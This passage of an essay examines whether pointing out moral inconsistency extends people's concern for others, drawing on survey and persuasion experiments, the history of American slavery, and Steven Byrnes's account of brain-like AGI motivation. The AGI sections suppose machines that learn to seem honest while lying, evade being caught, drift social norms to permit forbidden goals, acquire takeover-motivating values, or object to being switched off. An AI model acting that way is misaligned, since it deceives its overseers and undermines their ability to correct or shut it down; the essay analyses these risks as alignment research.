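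Wikisum's *Gibson* gives rough figures, taken from a set of graduate students' notes whose owner does not vouch for their accuracy. Support for the ban fell from about 67 per cent of participants to about 50 per cent after three arguments, and opposition fell from about 23 per cent to about 13 per cent. The arguments therefore moved a quarter of the intolerant participants and more than two-fifths of the tolerant ones.

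Tolerant people were more likely to change their minds, but the intolerant group was so much larger that more people moved towards tolerance (17 in every 100) than away from it (10 in every 100). If all Russians had heard the case against their first answer, the country might have become slightly more tolerant. In real politics, however, many people hear only one side. By the same figures, constant arguments for tolerance would have left Russians about evenly divided, while constant arguments for intolerance would have left 77 per cent in favour of the ban and 13 per cent against it.

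Marshall (2018), in *Taking Another Look at Counterarguments*, reviewed similar studies from countries including Russia, South Africa and Denmark, and reported that tolerant people were generally more likely to switch than intolerant people. Switching is also common on other subjects. Across 287 questions in American opinion polls, most about matters such as health care, an average of 38 per cent of people gave up their first answer after hearing a counterargument.

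Marshall also found that people switched more often later in a survey, and suggests that they may become more engaged and more willing to switch as it goes on. Each counterargument people had already heard raised the rate of switching by about four percentage points. This could have inflated both Russian figures, but it doesn't obviously explain the gap between them. People who had said yes to the first question were also about five points more likely to switch than those who had said no. That could help explain why tolerant people change their answers in surveys that ask whether to allow something, but the tolerant Russians had said no, because their question was about a ban.

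A better explanation may be that people who value democracy also value other things, such as public order, that an opponent of tolerance can appeal to. Gibson interviewed a national sample of Russians in 1996 and again in 1998, and found that those who supported democratic institutions were more likely to feel threatened by their political enemies. In *Becoming tolerant short term changes in Russian political culture*, he describes this as peculiar to Russia's unsettled situation. It makes sense there, because people who care about a new democracy have a reason to fear a party that might end it. Their support for democracy may then be both a reason to respect their enemies' liberty and their best argument for restricting it.

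Gibson's experiment shows that getting people to reconsider other people's liberty can make them more or less willing to support it. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wanting to be consistent, since people could have responded to any feature of the arguments.

### Rokeach's self-confrontation experiments

The strongest experimental evidence for the extension argument comes from the social psychologist Milton Rokeach, who began a long series of studies at Michigan State University in 1966. Rokeach tried to make people aware of conflicts he believed already existed among their values and attitudes, whereas researchers on cognitive dissonance usually created a conflict, for instance by having people write an essay they disagreed with.

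*Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change* (McLellan, 1974) describes the procedure. Students ranked 18 values by importance to themselves, then guessed how other students at the university had ranked them. The experimenter showed them the real results, in which freedom came first and equality eleventh, and suggested that students cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's.

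The students then said whether they sympathised with the civil rights movement and whether they had taken part in it. A second set of results showed how students who gave different answers had ranked the two values.

| Attitude to civil rights demonstrations | Rank of freedom | Rank of equality |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic, and had taken part | 6 | 5 |
| Sympathetic, but had not taken part | 1 | 11 |
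| Not sympathetic | 2 | 17 |

The experimenter suggested that opponents of civil rights might want freedom for themselves and not care about other people's, while supporters wanted it for others too. The students then compared these figures with their own rankings and said which ones of their own they were dissatisfied with. Nobody told them to change anything. A control group only ranked the values.

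In the main study, Rokeach tested the students again after three weeks, three to five months, and 15 to 17 months. Unlike the control group, those who had gone through the procedure generally ranked both freedom and equality higher than before. At the two later tests, their attitudes on race had also moved further towards equality than the control group's. The students who had gone through the procedure were more likely to join the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights organisation, and researchers still found differences in behaviour 21 months after the session.

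These results bear on every step of the extension argument, including the last, for which there is little other evidence. A single session appears to have changed what students valued and did for more than a year. The procedure also resembles the argument, since it starts from people's love of their own freedom and then has them consider everyone else's.

But a student can consistently rank freedom first and equality eleventh. She might want everybody to be free and care less about equality because she associates it with equal incomes. The low rank shows indifference to other people's freedom only on the experimenter's interpretation, so he may have given students a new accusation to answer rather than revealed a conflict they already had.

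McLellan tested 300 students to find out which parts of the procedure mattered. Some got the whole procedure, and others got a version that left out their own rankings, the other students' rankings or the experimenter's interpretation. Four weeks later, neither freedom nor equality had risen significantly in the rankings of students who had not seen their peers' rankings or had not heard the interpretation. An earlier experiment by Rokeach and McLellan had found that students did not need to write down their own rankings for the procedure to work.

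Apparently few students drew the unflattering conclusion from the figures alone. This fits the evidence that people are poor at finding their own inconsistencies and depend on others to point them out. It also means students may have changed because they wanted to resemble the people the experimenter admired. They can't simply have been copying the average student, who ranked equality only eleventh, but they may have been copying the civil rights activists.

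According to Rokeach's theory, people change a value when it conflicts with their self-image, for instance as fair-minded. McLellan acknowledges that researchers had assumed, without measuring it, that students saw themselves this way. He also thought that an experimenter could probably move values only in a direction that fit this self-image, which people learn from society. If so, the procedure works only on people who already believe that a decent person cares about equality. A student who was proud of looking after himself would have had no conflict to resolve.

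The argument's subject also seems to affect whether it changes people. When a researcher at the same university replaced freedom with happiness and civil rights with labour unions, but otherwise kept Rokeach's argument, students changed no more than a control group did. This suggests that the argument's format alone is not enough. Being called selfish about civil rights probably hurt more in the late 1960s than being called selfish about unions.

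The US Army tried a simplified version on new infantry officers. In *Self-Confrontation as a Means of Changing the Values and Behavior* (1983), Pleban, Dyer and colleagues selected 178 officers who had given a low rating to national security, physical fitness or a sense of accomplishment. About half received a letter saying that their peers and successful senior officers rated that value more highly. By the end of the course, ratings had risen by about a point on a seven-point scale whether or not the officers had received a letter. Pleban and colleagues attributed this to regression to the mean, the tendency of people chosen for unusually low scores to score closer to the average the next time.

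The officers who had received a letter about accomplishment did get higher ratings for leadership in the field and ran two miles in less time. But these were only two of 15 comparisons (three values and five measures of performance), and this group had only 40 officers. The experiment is also a weak test of moral consistency, because a letter about physical fitness contains no accusation of unfairness.

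In other studies the method worked well outside morality. *Value self confrontation as a method to aid in weight loss* describes an experiment with 87 overweight adults, which built on the finding that people who lose weight successfully tend to value wisdom above happiness. Participants who confronted their own value rankings lost more weight over two months than those who joined a discussion group or received no treatment, and they kept it off for another year. This suggests that the effects can last. But because valuing happiness above wisdom isn't unfair to anyone, the result also suggests that comparing oneself with people one would like to resemble may be enough to change behavior.

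In the most ambitious test, in 1979, Rokeach, Sandra Ball-Rokeach and Joel Grube turned the procedure into a half-hour television programme. People in one area of Washington State could watch it, but people in a similar city nearby could not. Those who watched without interruption later gave more money to racial equality and environmental causes than people in the other city. They had chosen to watch, so they may have been more generous to begin with, but they gave real money in response to letters that didn't mention the programme. Rokeach's results are hard to dismiss, though they are better evidence that confronting people can widen their concern than that people widen it by thinking on their own.

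### The dispute over reasoning and moral progress

In *A Better Ape* (2022), Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell use their model of moral consistency reasoning to explain the abolition of slavery and the decline of racism and homophobia, among other changes. On their account, people first learn new facts about those they have excluded, for instance that women do well in jobs once closed to them, or that racism causes great suffering. These facts make it harder to maintain that the groups differ in a relevant way, and many people then revise their moral views. Kumar and Campbell expect such progress to last longer than progress that spreads through fashion or prestigious people, because it rests on an appreciation of good reasons.

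The philosophers Paul Rehren and Charlie Blunden reply in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* that neither the general evidence about moral reasoning nor the historical evidence establishes this. Part of their objection to the general evidence is that the trolley experiments Kumar and Campbell cite produced only small shifts in judgment, much smaller than the change from thinking slavery just to thinking it unjust. Small shifts could add up if people reasoned about the same question often and each shift lasted, but researchers haven't measured how often people do this or whether the shifts last. Rehren also reviewed experiments that encouraged or hindered reflection in general, and most had no significant effect on moral judgments.

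The first part of the historical objection is that Kumar and Campbell mostly show that better information became available, which doesn't mean people absorbed it. For example, the internet has given the public far more access to science over the past three decades, yet average scientific knowledge has barely changed.

People may also have changed without much reasoning. Those who have more contact with another group tend to be less prejudiced against it, and Kumar and Campbell treat this contact as an important source of new facts. But unprejudiced people may simply be more willing to seek contact. Where contact does reduce prejudice, studies suggest that it does so mainly by lowering anxiety and increasing empathy, and less by increasing knowledge.

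Rehren and Blunden direct these objections at the claim that reasoning is a direct cause of moral progress, meaning that enough people reason their way to a new view to change society. They leave open an indirect role, in which a few people change their minds through argument and the rest follow because of law, prestige or pressure to conform. They are right that no historical case meets their standards for a direct cause. But their conclusion that the evidence offered so far should not change anyone's opinion at all seems too strong. Sometimes places shared a principle and an argument but differed in how much people stood to lose by acting on them, and comparing such places can provide some evidence.

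### Slavery and the American founding

The American colonists who rebelled against Britain often said Parliament was trying to enslave them, though many of them owned slaves. People pointed out this inconsistency at the time. In 1773, four enslaved men in Massachusetts (Peter Bestes, Sambo Freeman, Felix Holbrook and Chester Joie) wrote to members of the colony's legislature that they expected great things from men who had so nobly resisted attempts to enslave them. Two years later, the English writer Samuel Johnson asked why "the loudest yelps for liberty" came from slave drivers.

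Some slaveholders agreed that slavery could not be justified. Patrick Henry, the Virginian famous for demanding liberty or death, admitted in a private letter in 1773 that he owned slaves because living without them would be inconvenient. "I will not, I cannot justify it," he wrote, but he owned people until he died in 1799. He seems to have taken the first three steps of the extension argument: he accepted the principle, saw that it applied to the people he owned, and was at least uncomfortable about owning them.

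The constitution Massachusetts adopted in 1780 declared that all men are born free and equal. The next year, an enslaved woman known as Bett, later Elizabeth Freeman, sued for her freedom, and a jury granted it. In 1773 her owner, John Ashley, had hosted a committee that wrote a declaration against British rule, proclaiming that people are by nature equal, free and independent. In 1783, in a case about a man named Quock Walker, Chief Justice William Cushing told a jury that slavery was incompatible with the state's constitution. The federal census of 1790 recorded no slaves in Massachusetts, although some owners had probably sold people to other states first.

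Virginia had adopted very similar words in 1776. The first draft of its Declaration of Rights said that all men are by nature equally free and have certain inherent rights. Some delegates worried about what this implied for slavery, and the convention added that men have these rights "when they enter into a state of society". Slaveholders could then say that slaves had never entered it. In 1806, the Virginia judge George Wythe ruled that the declaration made freedom everyone's birthright. The state's highest court rejected his reasoning but freed the women in the case because they appeared to descend from a Native American woman.

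In 1806, the Virginia judge St. George Tucker rejected the argument that the state's Declaration of Rights made slaves free, writing that it had never been meant to cover them. Ten years earlier, he had published a plan for gradually abolishing slavery in Virginia. In it, he complained that Americans had fought for liberty while imposing far worse oppression on others than they had suffered themselves. The legislature set the plan aside, and Tucker kept his own slaves.

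People in Virginia and Massachusetts held nearly the same principle and heard the same argument, but white Virginians would have had to give up far more to apply the principle consistently. In 1790, about 39 per cent of Virginia's people were enslaved, while black people made up less than 2 per cent of the population of Massachusetts. John Adams wrote in 1795 that argument might have had some weight in ending slavery in Massachusetts, but that the real cause was the growing number of white workers who did not want to compete with slaves.

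Self-interest can't be the whole explanation. Slavery was about as marginal to the Massachusetts economy in 1750, when no court would have struck it down. The revolutionary principles gave Freeman and Walker a legal claim, and judges and juries who did not own them accepted it. The argument and slavery's small role in the economy were probably both necessary. The white workers Adams mentioned and the service of black soldiers in the war may also have helped, but nobody can now separate these influences precisely.

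Some Virginians did act against their interests. After the state made it easier to free slaves in 1782, its free black population grew from roughly 2,000 to about 20,000 by 1800. Many who freed slaves cited natural rights or their religion. But the number of people enslaved in Virginia also grew, and the national total rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860.

Defenders of slavery eventually tried to remove the conflict without ending slavery, either by narrowing the principle of equality or by rejecting it. In the Dred Scott case of 1857, Chief Justice Roger Taney held that the Declaration of Independence had not included black people, since otherwise the conduct of the men who wrote it would have been "utterly and flagrantly inconsistent" with what they said. He assumed that respectable men are consistent, and so narrowed the principle to fit what they had done. Others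 rejected the principle. Senator John C. Calhoun said in 1848 that it was false that all men are born free and equal, and in 1861 Alexander Stephens, vice president of the Confederacy, called the founders' belief in racial equality an error. Two or three generations of public criticism had made the defenders of slavery more consistent and, if anything, more committed to slavery.

In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah observed that the main arguments against the Atlantic slave trade, duelling and foot-binding were familiar long before these practices ended. He thought people gave up the practices when they came to see them as dishonourable. In Britain, for example, working people came to regard slavery as an insult to the dignity of labour.

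In a 2014 lecture on British abolition, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that power biases people's moral reasoning in their own favour, so those they dominate usually have to protest as well as argue. Petitions, boycotts and slave revolts made slavery harder to ignore and harder to defend. When societies then tried emancipation, they learned that the disasters its opponents had predicted did not follow. Rehren and Blunden's demands for evidence apply to these theories as well, since the effects of honour and protest are no easier to separate from other changes at the time than the effects of reasoning.

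The British Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the empire, after mass petitions at home and a large revolt in Jamaica. It paid slaveholders 20 million pounds in compensation, which reduced the financial loss for the people who had most to lose from applying the principle of liberty consistently. It paid the enslaved people nothing and made most of them work for their former owners for several more years.

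In the United States, slavery ended through a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people. The argument that slavery violated the country's founding principles had helped build the northern opposition that elected Abraham Lincoln in 1860, but it had persuaded far fewer slave owners. Lincoln had promised to stop slavery from spreading, and eleven southern states seceded after he won. He fought at first to restore the Union, while so many enslaved people fled to his armies that the government had to decide what to do with them. In 1863 he declared enslaved people in rebel territory free as a war measure, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery throughout the country in 1865.

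## Whether a brain-like AGI would tolerate inconsistency as people do

Patrick Henry admitted that he could not justify owning people, but he kept owning them for the rest of his life. Whether a brain-like AGI could tolerate such a conflict depends on what would motivate it to act. Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety at the research organisation Astera, has given the most detailed account of this.

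### A learning system steered by innate drives

In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), an overview of his revised series, Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. In his account, the cortex learns nearly everything from experience, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain circuits that evolution built. Those circuits supply the brain's rewards, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good. Byrnes argues that every other human desire, including the desire for justice, grows out of such rewards. He compares the brain with MuZero, a game-playing program that learns from rewards. He writes that if MuZero's reward is always zero, it will act at random forever, and "it won't start fighting for justice".

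Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker disagree, and think the cortex comes with specialised abilities built in. But if Byrnes is right, reasoning can produce a moral concern only by connecting a new case to something the reasoner already cares about.

The connection works through what Byrnes calls valence, the brain's ongoing assessment of whether each thought is good or bad. In *Valence & Normativity* (2023), part of a series of posts on the subject, he explains that ideas pick up valence from other ideas they occur with. An argument moves someone to act only if it leads to an idea she already likes. Most people are moved by an argument that the oppressed will get justice, but nobody is moved by an argument that trousers ought to have an even number of belt loops, because nobody cares about belt loops.

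In this account, most moral motivation comes from two rewards, which Byrnes describes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that she is suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that people one likes or admires have good feelings about oneself. Those people needn't be present or even real, so someone can care how she would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. Byrnes thinks this habit of imagining approval develops into pride and into following norms when nobody is watching. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he argues that the desires people endorse in themselves are roughly the ones that would impress their friends and idols. The brain cells that would produce these two rewards are still hypothetical.

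A brain-like AGI would have neither reward unless its programmers put them in, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to do that for Approval Reward. Without it, he expects reflection to help an AGI find better ways to get what it wants but to change little about what it wants. The AGI could still have conflicting desires, but it wouldn't wish to be rid of one, as a smoker might wish she didn't want to smoke. It would try to keep its desires as they were, because an agent that stops wanting something is less likely to get it. It would therefore have a reason to resist the extension argument, which is supposed to give an agent a new value. An AGI with Approval Reward might change a great deal on reflection, perhaps more than people do, because it could edit itself.

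### What Byrnes writes about inconsistency

Byrnes mentions inconsistency briefly in *Valence & Normativity*, when he describes someone trying to work out the moral thing to do. She may imagine a child suffering, wonder whether to trust her gut, or ask what her friends would think if they could read her mind. She finds she has preferences about all of these things. She may notice that some of them conflict, and then she thinks further thoughts in which "these different preferences may duke it out".

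He doesn't expect the outcome of this conflict to be predictable. A person who comes to like a new way of thinking changes the rules for the rest of her deliberation, whereas in mathematics the axioms settle which theorems follow. Where she ends up may therefore depend on what she happened to consider first, and she might keep returning to the same positions. Since some people feel compassion or the wish for admiration more strongly than others, two people could reflect indefinitely and still disagree.

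In the same post, Byrnes treats inconsistency between words and deeds as normal. He suggests that a person's "values" are whatever she says they are when somebody asks. Someone who says she values being a good friend may well be a bad one, but she will usually feel bad about it, deny it, avoid the question or find an excuse. He would doubt that friendship was one of her values only if she did none of these. He explains the gap by noting that stating a value is itself an act. While she is speaking, she is vividly aware of how she sounds, but the effort of living up to her words lies in the future. That could explain why people give up more money in imagined choices than in real ones.

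These remarks are about people, and Byrnes doesn't apply them to the question of whether an AGI would treat like cases alike. The answers below are inferences from his account, and he might not accept them.

### Why such a machine would reason towards what it wanted

*Valence & Beliefs* (2023), the next post in the series, explains why wanting something to be true doesn't normally make people believe it. The brain corrects its beliefs by predicting what the senses will report and learning from its mistakes, so someone who opens an empty wallet sees that it is empty, however much she hoped for money. But desires also control what people look at and think about. Someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent can search for news about violent socialists, read the first fifty stories, avoid thinking about what she is doing, and end up sincerely convinced.

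Byrnes thinks much the same happens when people search their own minds. Someone who wants to open a coconut keeps the pleasant thought of the open coconut in mind while she tries to think of ways to open it, and that thought keeps her going. A designer looking for ways her own product could fail has to keep an unpleasant thought in mind, so she tends to stop early. This is one reason organisations set up "red teams", groups whose job is to find the flaws in someone else's plan and who therefore want to find them.

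If this is right, Anna will find it easy to look for differences between her own conduct and her manager's, because finding them would let her conclude that she did nothing wrong. She is likely to give up sooner when looking for similarities, because they would mean she owes him an apology. Her categories may also shift. Byrnes argues that the brain uses valence to group things, so someone who likes religion and dislikes Scientology may sincerely feel that Scientology isn't a religion. Anna could similarly come to think that the colleagues who deserve a hearing are the ones she doesn't mind hearing.

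Byrnes doubts that programmers could keep self-deception out of an AGI. A machine that can steer its thinking towards promising questions can also steer it away from unwelcome answers, and he thinks a machine without that ability would struggle to do original science. But he expects a clever machine to learn habits that correct for the problem, as people sometimes do. Hardly anyone deceives themselves about whether they have packed an umbrella, because they would get wet. People deceive themselves far more about politics, where being wrong rarely harms them directly.

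Mistaken moral excuses seem more like mistaken political beliefs than mistaken predictions of rain, which experience soon corrects. If an AGI wrongly decides that two cases differ, nothing corrects it unless somebody objects. It could therefore become extremely accurate about the physical world while staying biased about its own conduct.

### Reasons to expect humanlike tolerance

Neither Sympathy Reward nor Approval Reward rewards an agent for making its judgments consistent. If an AGI with Sympathy Reward helps one person and ignores another in the same position, it misses only the pleasure of helping the second person, and it can avoid any distress by not thinking about her. Under Approval Reward, inconsistency feels bad to the AGI only when it imagines that someone it admires has noticed and disapproves. If the people it admires don't mind double standards, it won't feel bad about its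 own.

An AGI might also learn to look consistent without being consistent. Byrnes describes a similar problem with honesty. An AGI that wants a person's approval will find that the person approves whenever it seems honest. Seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, so the AGI may end up "happy to lie, cheat, and steal to gain approval". An AGI that learned to seem fair without being fair would show moral hypocrisy in Batson's sense.

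Great power could make this worse. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. A superintelligent machine could make plans that gave nobody a realistic chance of catching it, so imagining being caught might no longer deter it. But after examining his motives more carefully, Byrnes decides that pride matters more than fear. He worries about being caught in a lie even when people wouldn't much mind, yet he is hardly bothered by annoying people in public when he is sure he is right. He concludes that pride in a virtue can survive an extreme imbalance of power, though not automatically. If an AGI took pride in being consistent, that pride might survive too.

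Moral concern also has flexible limits. Byrnes thinks people have innate detectors for other people, which respond to things like faces, speech and soft touch. These detectors reliably respond to family members and ignore bacteria, but many cases fall in between. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines may start to care about them because she has read a blog post or because her friends care. She may also exclude a person from her concern because that person's suffering is unpleasant to think about.

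The designers of an AGI would choose its detectors. Byrnes leans towards making it care specifically about people and treat animals well to the extent that people want it to. That may be sensible, but it distinguishes humans from all other animals, and Singer would ask what morally relevant difference justifies the distinction. An AGI that couldn't tolerate arbitrary distinctions might reject this one.

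Designers may prefer a machine that tolerates some inconsistency. Byrnes worries that an AGI could be indifferent to people, but also that it could spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears, which might happen if it accepted every argument for extending its concern. He describes a more general dilemma about whether to fix an AGI's values. Fixing them rules out moral growth, and the values may break down as the world changes, but if designers leave them open, they can't predict what the AGI will eventually want.

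Consistency would not always protect people. In an imaginary debate with himself, Byrnes considers an AGI that wants to follow society's norms but also has a goal those norms forbid. It might gradually change the norms, perhaps without intending to, until they allowed what it wanted, and so never break a rule it professed. Byrnes's optimistic side replies that an AGI with foresight would notice the drift and disapprove of it. Byrnes treats the outcome as depending on balancing the AGI's motives correctly, which nobody knows how to do.

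### Reasons to expect less tolerance

Some human inconsistency persists only because people forget their earlier judgments. In the Swedish park experiment, many people defended the opposite of an answer they had given a few minutes earlier. An AGI could keep a record of every judgment it made. Ten thousand judgments form about 50 million pairs, far more than a person could compare, but a fast AGI might check them all if it wanted to.

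An AGI that searches better would also find better excuses. Suppose each difference it considers has an independent 5 per cent chance of seeming good enough to justify treating two cases differently. If it considers ten differences, it has a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one that seems good enough. If it considers a hundred, the chance is above 99 per cent. Greater intelligence should therefore help the AGI notice the conflict, which is step 2 of the extension argument, but it could easily make step 4 less likely.

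Programmers could run many copies of an AGI and have them check one another. People judge arguments more strictly when they think someone else made them, and a copy that didn't know whose argument it was reading might do the same. But the copies would share their drives and perhaps their memories, so an excuse that suited one would probably suit them all. Byrnes's comments on red teams suggest that rewarding some copies for finding inconsistencies in the others could help.

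Pride in finding and telling the truth could create a stronger pull towards consistency. Byrnes would like to build an AGI that enjoys working out what is true and telling people about it, although he expects this plan to fail and favours it only because the others look worse. He says a man might become a proud wine connoisseur because his friends admire connoisseurs, or because he loves wine, comes to admire other people who love it, and then takes pride in being like them. Byrnes thinks his own scrupulous honesty developed in the second way, from a dislike of feeling confused. An AGI with the same dislike might be uncomfortable holding two verdicts that it couldn't reconcile.

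A brain-like AGI that cared about accuracy would at least have more trouble keeping false excuses. If it refused to hear an assistant who plainly had something useful to say, it could not easily tell itself that he didn't. But it could honestly say "I want a hearing, and I don't care whether he gets one" without holding any false belief. Caring about accuracy would put pressure on such an AGI to be consistent only if it also believed that it was fair.

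In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo describes a more general process by that name, in which an agent learns to represent its earlier values "as examples or special cases of other simpler and more broadly-scoped values". Suppose an AGI has learned to ask patients before treating them and to let employees explain their plans. It might come to see both as ways of respecting people's choices, and then respect choices it had never considered before. This would lead to the result expected from the extension argument, without anyone having to point out a contradiction.

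Ngo regards the process mainly as a danger, because he considers it the most plausible way for AGIs to acquire broad goals that give them a reason to take over. A simple value that fits every earlier case can still be the wrong one. For example, the habits of asking patients and listening to employees are also special cases of keeping people content, which a machine could do by drugging them. Byrnes fears something similar from Sympathy Reward on its own, which might lead an AGI to strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips.

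It is also unclear why an agent would want to organize its values into a system. When two of its values conflict, it can follow whichever feels stronger at the time, as people often do. In the formal model of reflective equilibrium, an agent gives up its original judgments for a simple principle only if it puts enough weight on simplicity. Neither of Byrnes's rewards supplies that weight directly. An agent might still learn a preference for simple theories from science, where they often succeed, and then apply it to its values.

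All these comparisons depend on the machine being something like a person with extra abilities, which Byrnes warns against assuming. Human drives have always operated in beings that grow up in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed, so the same drives might produce quite different behaviour in an AGI. The experiments on people are therefore weak evidence, either way, about how much inconsistency such a machine would tolerate.

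### Why a coherent agent can still be unfair

Only some inconsistency is expensive, so a highly intelligent agent would not necessarily become consistent. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for any exchange it prefers. It starts with juice, pays a penny to swap it for coffee, pays another to swap the coffee for tea, and pays a third to swap the tea for juice. It now has what it started with and is three pence poorer, and its preferences would lead it to make the same trades again. Philosophers call this a money pump. An agent that notices it is losing money this way has a good reason to change its preferences.

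Unfairness doesn't work like this. Suppose a thoroughly selfish version of Anna ranks four possibilities from best to worst:

1. I get a hearing and my assistant doesn't.
2. We both get one.
3. Neither of us gets one.
4. He gets one and I don't.

Someone who ranks her own interests above another person's, only because they are hers, can do so without her ranking being circular. Nobody can then lead her through a series of trades that she likes and leave her poorer than when she began. An AGI could rank its own interests above humanity's in the same way and still be coherent. The theory of rational choice therefore offers little support for the extension argument, because an agent's preferences can fit together without the agent caring about anyone else.

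The two kinds of consistency overlap when an agent's judgment of a case depends on how people describe it. Many philosophers showed this dependence when they read about the same options in terms of lives saved or deaths. An agent that paid to switch to one option under the first description, and paid to switch back under the second, would lose money every time. A machine that learned to avoid such losses would tend to judge the same case the same way however people worded it, but it would have no similar reason to treat two different people alike.

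People can punish unfairness by refusing to cooperate with someone who breaks the rules she holds them to. Singer's nut-taker faced that penalty. An AGI would face it too, but only while it needed people's cooperation and they could see what it was doing.

### What this means for liberty

Suppose designers give an AGI a norm of fairness but no drive for autonomy, so it never minds when people overrule it. Asking it "How would you like it?" could then do more harm than good. The AGI can sincerely answer that it wouldn't mind, and if it assumes that people are like itself, it will see nothing wrong with overruling them. It would also pass Hare's test, because it would accept the same treatment if it were in their place.

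This machine could conclude that people's liberty deserves respect only by starting from something else it considered unfair, perhaps breaking a promise. It would then have to see that overruling people resembles breaking a promise in the relevant way, and care about the resemblance. It would have no resentment of its own to draw on and nothing to gain from the conclusion, so only a concern for consistency could lead it there.

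Sympathy could protect people's liberty more directly. Most people hate having no say over their own lives, and an AGI with Sympathy Reward would dislike making them miserable. But this protection would last only as long as losing their liberty made people unhappy, and a sufficiently powerful AGI might find a way to change that. Approval Reward may help more. Byrnes thinks it leads people to respect one another's preferences, not just their comfort.

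An AGI that wanted its own freedom would find the argument much more attractive, because "Anyone who wants to run her own life should be free to do so" would give it a claim against its owners. Motivated reasoning, which often helps people avoid principles, would help the AGI accept this one. The AGI would then find it harder to deny people the same freedom. Still, it could narrow the principle, as Virginia's convention did, perhaps by limiting it to beings that understand their choices as well as it does. It would probably also apply the principle to itself first, by objecting when people tried to switch it off.

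People usually seem to need others to challenge their moral inconsistencies, and advocates of AI rights could do this for an AGI. If they told it that freedom matters whoever has it, the AGI could hardly use that argument without learning that it also applies to humans. But advocates tend to focus on what others owe those they defend. Opponents of AI rights would have more reason to ask whether the AGI respected anyone else's freedom.

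The mathematical linguist András Kornai has proposed relying on logic instead. In a 2014 paper, *Bounding the impact of AGI*, he argued that any AGI at least as autonomous and rational as a human would have to behave morally, provided that someone could formally show that Gewirth's argument is conclusive. Kornai and two colleagues developed the idea further in *Safety without alignment*.

The computer-checked proofs don't yet meet Kornai's condition, because critics can reject one of the premises without contradicting themselves. On Byrnes's account, even a sound argument would not be enough by itself, because a proof is one more series of thoughts and moves an agent only if the agent cares about the conclusion or dislikes contradicting itself. Kornai could reply that an agent that ignored a proof it understood would not be fully rational. That may be a reasonable definition of rationality,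 but engineers would then have to show that their machine met it, and a machine can be very good at planning without being rational in this sense.

### Evidence from language models

Nobody has announced a brain-like AGI, but researchers have run some of the psychologists' experiments on language models. Byrnes stresses that language models get most of their abilities from imitating human text, whereas a brain-like AGI would learn to act from rewards, so we can't assume the two would behave alike. A language model might reproduce a human reaction without having whatever causes it in people.

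In 2025, Steven Lehr and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, then asked the model what it thought of him. Its opinions moved towards the position it had argued, and moved much further when the researchers gave it the impression that it could choose which essay to write. Lehr and colleagues suggested that the model had something that functions like a human sense of self.

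Critics objected that the result can be explained without cognition or dissonance. A language model produces each answer by continuing the text it is given, which here included a one-sided essay about Putin. An answer that agrees with the essay is a likely continuation, whether or not anything in the model resembles discomfort.

The effect of choice is harder to explain this way. But GPT-4o's vast training text probably included many descriptions of dissonance experiments, and it may have learned from them how participants are supposed to behave. In the replication in 39 laboratories, reminding students that they were free to refuse made no difference to how far they changed their views. GPT-4o therefore matched the textbook descriptions more closely than the students did, which makes this explanation more plausible.

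Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested moral judgments more directly in another 2025 study. They asked several language models for advice on moral dilemmas and compared the answers with Americans' answers. Most of the models were biased towards answering "no", so they tended to reverse their advice when the researchers reworded a question to make "no" mean the opposite. People did not have this bias. The researchers also compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training had probably caused the bias. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but the study shows that a machine with an excellent memory for text can be inconsistent in a way that people aren't.

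Language models may also give reasons that differ from the ones they used. In a 2025 study by Keenan Samway and colleagues, models answered more than 600 trolley problems. They mostly appealed to duties when they reasoned before answering, but appealed more to consequences when they explained an answer afterwards. This resembles the human habit of finding reasons for a verdict after reaching it, although a model could also switch styles simply because people write differently when deliberating than when defending a decision.

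In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. The choices of more capable models were more coherent, as if the models were ranking everything on a single scale. On that scale, GPT-4o valued the lives of people from some countries more than those of people from others. The model had to choose, and it might have called the lives equally valuable if the researchers had offered that answer. Even so, the models' preferences became more coherent without becoming impartial.

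*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) reports the most encouraging result for the extension argument. Older Claude models that were trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas almost completely stopped misbehaving in a test that put them in fictional dilemmas of their own. Learning what to tell other people changed what the models did themselves, which is roughly what Anna has to achieve. Training on documents that explained how Claude should behave, and why, also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the models' scores on it, but not their results in separate audits.

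Training these models to give better advice also improved their own conduct, but they did not necessarily notice a contradiction and decide to resolve it. The effects of training don't always spread this far. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A developer who teaches a model to respect patients' decisions can't assume it will also let an assistant plan his own work.
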